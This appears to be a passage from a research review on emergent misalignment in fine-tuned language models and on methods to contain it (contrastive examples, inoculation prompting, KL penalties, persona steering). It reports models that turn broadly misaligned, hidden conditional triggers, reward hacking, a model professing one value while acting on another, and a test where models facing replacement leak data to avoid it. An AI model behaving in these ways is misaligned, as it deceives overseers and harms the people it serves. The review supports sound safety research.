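A rival explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its earlier safety training. If so, safety training had only suppressed the harmful behaviour, and any further training could bring it back. This explanation fits well with the drift towards the base model that Hunter and colleagues found, and with the misalignment that Zhang and colleagues found after training on upvoted chemistry answers.

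But forgetting can't easily explain the larger effects. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. Domingues and colleagues found that training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, even though this was also further training. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the base model and found that their scores on individual questions correlated only modestly, at about 0.3. Forgetting probably accounts for a small general shift, and bad examples add a larger one.

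The model also does not simply become worse at answering questions. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may have inflated its misalignment score. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but was only moderately misaligned. The evil models in Su and colleagues' study kept their general knowledge.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that misalignment is a by-product of how networks store information. A network represents more features than it can keep separate, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes research that attributes emergent misalignment to this overlap. If that's right, a model could become misaligned without learning anything about what kind of character would write the training examples.

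Nadaf tried to separate the two explanations in Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of persona directions, which were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. When these directions were added to the activity of the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. Keeping the directions out of the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented misalignment.

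The structure therefore exists before fine-tuning and can cause misalignment. At the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the same code framed as being for teaching, as the character account predicts. But ordinary harmless conversation pushed it slightly more strongly than either, so most of the initial push must come from something other than the intentions behind the examples.

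Nadaf's last test spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. This should increase misalignment if the model infers a character, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character, but dilute it if misalignment is a by-product. The mixture made misaligned answers more probable than a simple combination of four separately trained updates did, but the result reversed when the measure also included the probability of *aligned* answers. The misalignment rate of the generated answers, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, was 26.9% for the mixture and averaged 15.4% for the single subjects, a difference that could be due to chance.

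## Narrow the effect of training

If a developer finds that training for one trait has changed others, they can alter the training examples, their prompts, the loss, or the model's internal activity during training. Changing the examples is the natural place to start because it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Examples that separate two motives

When training examples fit two values equally well, the developer can add examples in which the values lead to different choices. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how few such examples it takes to change which value a model follows. Their models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following the rules of a fictional charter or by maximising profit. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who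 follow the charter, then on 8,192 choices that fit both the charter and the profit motive. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the motives conflicted and the dispatcher chose profit. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, replacing 2% of the examples with cases in which the dispatcher followed the charter cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. A few examples in which the motives conflict can therefore strongly affect which value a model learns, whether or not it is the intended one.

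The main drawback is that someone has to think of the rival motive and write cases that separate it from the intended one. It isn't enough to choose examples that clearly show the intended motive. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) assembled 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values, keeping only pairs in which one answer fitted the value clearly better, but the better answers may also be warmer or longer.

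To check whether contrasting examples have worked, developers need to look at what the model does when the motives conflict. Asking it about its values can mislead them. In chat, the model that had switched to pursuing profit endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it.

Adding good examples without a contrast can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the model was instructed to format its answers as a Python string. The good examples had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the insecure code examples, so developers should include such prompts in their tests.

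### Reasons as well as examples

Developers can also teach the model why the examples are right. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed a taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same taste to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

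The method also reduced more serious misbehaviour. In one test, a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases originally and 5% after training on both explanatory documents and example conversations. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rate only to 48%.

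In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar at Anthropic. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered its rate of misaligned actions in similar scenarios from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got these answers by giving the model extra instructions, so the answers may have been better in other ways too.

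Stated reasons help, but they have clear limits. The charter in the trading experiment had seven rules, and one version of the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% without them. The documents had much less effect when Baines and colleagues used reward training instead of written examples. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the profitable ship.

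### Asking for the unwanted trait

Sometimes every training example shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and rewriting them all would take a lot of work. With inoculation prompting, developers keep the answers as they are and add an instruction to the training prompts to show the unwanted trait. They remove this instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. The likely reason is that the instruction already makes Spanish words probable, so they add little to the loss, and gradient descent barely changes the model's general tendency to use Spanish. The capitals are still improbable, so training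 makes the model more likely to use them.

The same idea applies to emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The wording had to describe the problem, and an instruction that mentioned writing code but not flaws had no such benefit. This may also explain why training on insecure code causes less misalignment when the user requests the code for a class, since the request already gives a reason for the flaws.

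In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose the instruction. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted trait before training. In four of five cases, this predicted how well the instruction worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. In a maths task, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced flattery far more than an instruction to "respond" as if it was.

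Inoculation prompting takes almost no extra work, and Anthropic has reported that it cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in its production training. But the unwanted trait may survive in a conditional form. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as those answers. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most training runs, but adding the inoculation instruction back to the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Some of the models called themselves Hitler even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Training on a model's own answers, as reward training does, weakened such effects in GPT-4.1 but didn't remove them.

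The method also fails if no instruction can bring out the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a temporary set of added weights. They trained these weights to produce the unwanted trait, froze them while a second set learned the task, and then discarded the first set. In one test, a model trained only on French written in a cipher learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine tests, though with wide confidence intervals, the simplest version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting and left fewer triggers, but preserved less of the wanted trait.

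### Penalties for changing the model

Inoculation requires developers to name the unwanted trait. A penalty can discourage change in general:

loss = task loss + *λ* × KL(new model, original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can calculate the divergence on the training examples or on unrelated text. If they use unrelated text, the penalty leaves the model free to change on the target task.

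A penalty can prevent unanticipated changes. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data and measured how much they endorsed narcissistic, manipulative and callous statements. With large amounts of training, endorsement clearly rose under ordinary fine-tuning and inoculation prompting, but it did not rise significantly under a KL penalty.

How much the penalty hinders learning depends on how much the new task differs from what the model already does. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) calculated the penalty on the training examples themselves. They taught Qwen2.5-7B algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the easiest swapped version from 0% to 30%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0%. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering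 questions in Faroese. Failure to learn an unfamiliar task is therefore a sign that the penalty is too strong or covers the wrong text.

The same researchers got better results by mixing in ordinary good examples amounting to 5% of the data. They left out refusals and chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Becoming broadly misaligned would raise the loss on these examples, so training on them penalises it. This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 94% across four datasets and largely preserved the narrow behaviour. However, the researchers measured this on the eight standard questions in three formats, so misalignment might still appear in response to prompts about medicine or law that resemble the bad examples.

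### Why training favours the broad solution

Penalties also help show whether a narrow solution exists. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty could suppress broad misalignment, but that it is harder for a model to become narrowly misaligned than generally misaligned.

One measure of difficulty is the size of the change to the weights, √(ΣΔ*w*²), where Δ*w* is the change in each weight. The broad solution needed a smaller change. If two changes improve performance on the training examples equally, gradient descent will tend to reach the smaller one sooner. The broad solution was also more stable. When Soligo and colleagues continued training without the penalty, the misalignment spread after a small amount of training.

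This fits with the fact that Zhang and colleagues could not find a narrow solution by varying the learning rate, because a different schedule doesn't bring the narrow solution any closer. It also means that a penalty at one stage may not be enough, because the narrow behaviour could become broad if a customer later fine-tunes the model without the penalty.

### Steering along a persona direction

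If a shared character makes the broad solution easy to reach, developers can try to intervene on the model's internal representation of that character. They calculate a persona direction by taking the model's average activity when it follows an evil prompt and subtracting its average activity when it follows a helpful one. In preventative steering, they add this direction to the model's activity during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. As with inoculation, the unwanted trait is already present, so training puts less pressure on the model to strengthen it.

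In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, this reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 97%. But it often weakened the narrow behaviour too, and it did badly in reward training. Qwen2.5-3B solved 66% of a set of maths problems before training and 91% after ordinary reward training, but only 38% after reward training with strong steering. The steering probably spoiled the attempts the model was meant to learn from.

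Steering can also change traits other than its target. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned models on made-up facts while steering along a direction for making things up. At the highest steering strength, Qwen2.5-14B still made things up at least 70% of the time, but its rate of complying with harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 91.2% to 6.3%. The fine-tuning data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may have largely reversed this.

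Other side effects were unwelcome. When the researchers steered against flattery instead, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the shifts in safety. Each result comes from a single training run.

Suppressing a persona direction can either reduce or increase misalignment. In work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), removing the direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, but steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from it during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think pushing activity along the direction below its normal level led training to compensate by strengthening the persona.

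### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf avoided this problem in July 2026 by removing the activity along several persona directions, which together form a subspace, instead of pushing it the other way. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and *h* is the model's activity at some point in the text, the projection is:

*h*(new) = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

Nadaf used the persona directions found in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning and compared these interventions:

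| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activity during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activity | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% |

The last row tests a different way of protecting the model. Removing the subspace from the model's activity stops later layers from using the character during training, so strengthening the character no longer lowers the loss. Removing it from the gradient only stops certain weights from changing in ways that write directly into the subspace. Other weight changes can still alter the inputs to those weights, and this may activate the character.

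Developers can't identify which weights to protect just by finding where a trait appears in a model's activity. Similarly, a breeder can't identify the genetic variants behind an animal's fearfulness just by measuring how fearful it is. The gradient and activity experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because the gradient experiment trained fewer kinds of weights, though each experiment had its own control.

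The successful intervention wasn't precise either. The fine-tuning was supposed to teach bad advice on one subject, but the model's score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because both the narrow score and the measure of broad misalignment used the same alignment judgement. But bad advice on one subject may also depend on the character that Nadaf removed. Removing the subspace from the model's activity after fine-tuning was less effective, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment.

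### Gain and spillover together

A method that stops a model from learning anything will produce no spillover, so developers have to measure both spillover and how well the model learns the target behaviour. The results from Kaczér and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B allow a direct comparison. The target behaviour was bad medical advice, which stands in here for any narrow trait. Both columns of changes are in percentage points from the original model.

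| Method | Gain in target behaviour | Rise in general misalignment | Spillover per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.5 | 19.7 | 0.38 |
| Inoculation prompting | 52.2 | 9.7 | 0.19 |
| KL penalty | 35.5 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Selected good examples | 52.1 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Preventative steering | 29.4 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

Steering has by far the lowest ratio, but it loses more than 40% of the gain. A developer who needs at least 90% of the gain would choose the selected examples. Each result comes from a single run, so the small difference in general misalignment between the KL penalty and the selected examples may be due to chance.

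The table has the same weakness as a breeder's restricted index, which can hold constant only the traits that the breeder measures. These methods were meant to prevent general misalignment, so a fair test also needs held-out traits, which the developer measures but doesn't use to design or tune the method.

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more willing to admit uncertainty by 1.0 standard deviations, and fine-tuning with a penalty does so by 0.7. Ten held-out traits move by an average of 0.20 in the first model and 0.07 in the second, after subtracting the changes in a copy trained on neutral examples. The ratio of this spillover to the intended gain is 0.20 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. If the developer had instead stopped ordinary fine-tuning at a gain of 0.7, and all the traits had moved in proportion, the spillover would have been 0.14. That is twice as much as with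 the penalty, so the penalty made the change more precise as well as smaller.

An average can hide one serious change, such as a large drop in refusals, so developers should also limit how much each important trait may change. They should score every run with the same judge and threshold, because changing either can substantially alter the misalignment rate for identical answers, according to research described by Domingues and colleagues.

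### When a broad effect is useful

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will face, so they often want the effects of training to spread to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues hope that if a model has a detailed picture of a good character, training it on some of that character's traits will bring out the rest. In their most efficient dataset, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this data reduced harmful actions as much as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The smaller dataset also improved behaviour more on a wider assessment.

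Which methods look best depends on what a study tests. Riché and colleagues tested whether a wanted trait spread to new situations while an unwanted one didn't. The KL penalty did worst of the established methods because it tends to limit the spread of both traits. Kaczér and colleagues mostly tested whether a behaviour stayed narrow, which favours penalties. For a value such as honesty, developers usually want the change to reach every situation but not every trait.

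Good behaviour can spread quickly after misalignment. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples, and OpenAI reports that the examples can be unrelated to the original bad data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports rapid recovery, but traces much of it to differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned again after the repair. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in good answers written for that study, so it doesn't explain the earlier results.

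The repair may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment on standard questions in GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. Adding the Python formatting instruction raised the rate to 0.41%, which is still low but about ten times as high.
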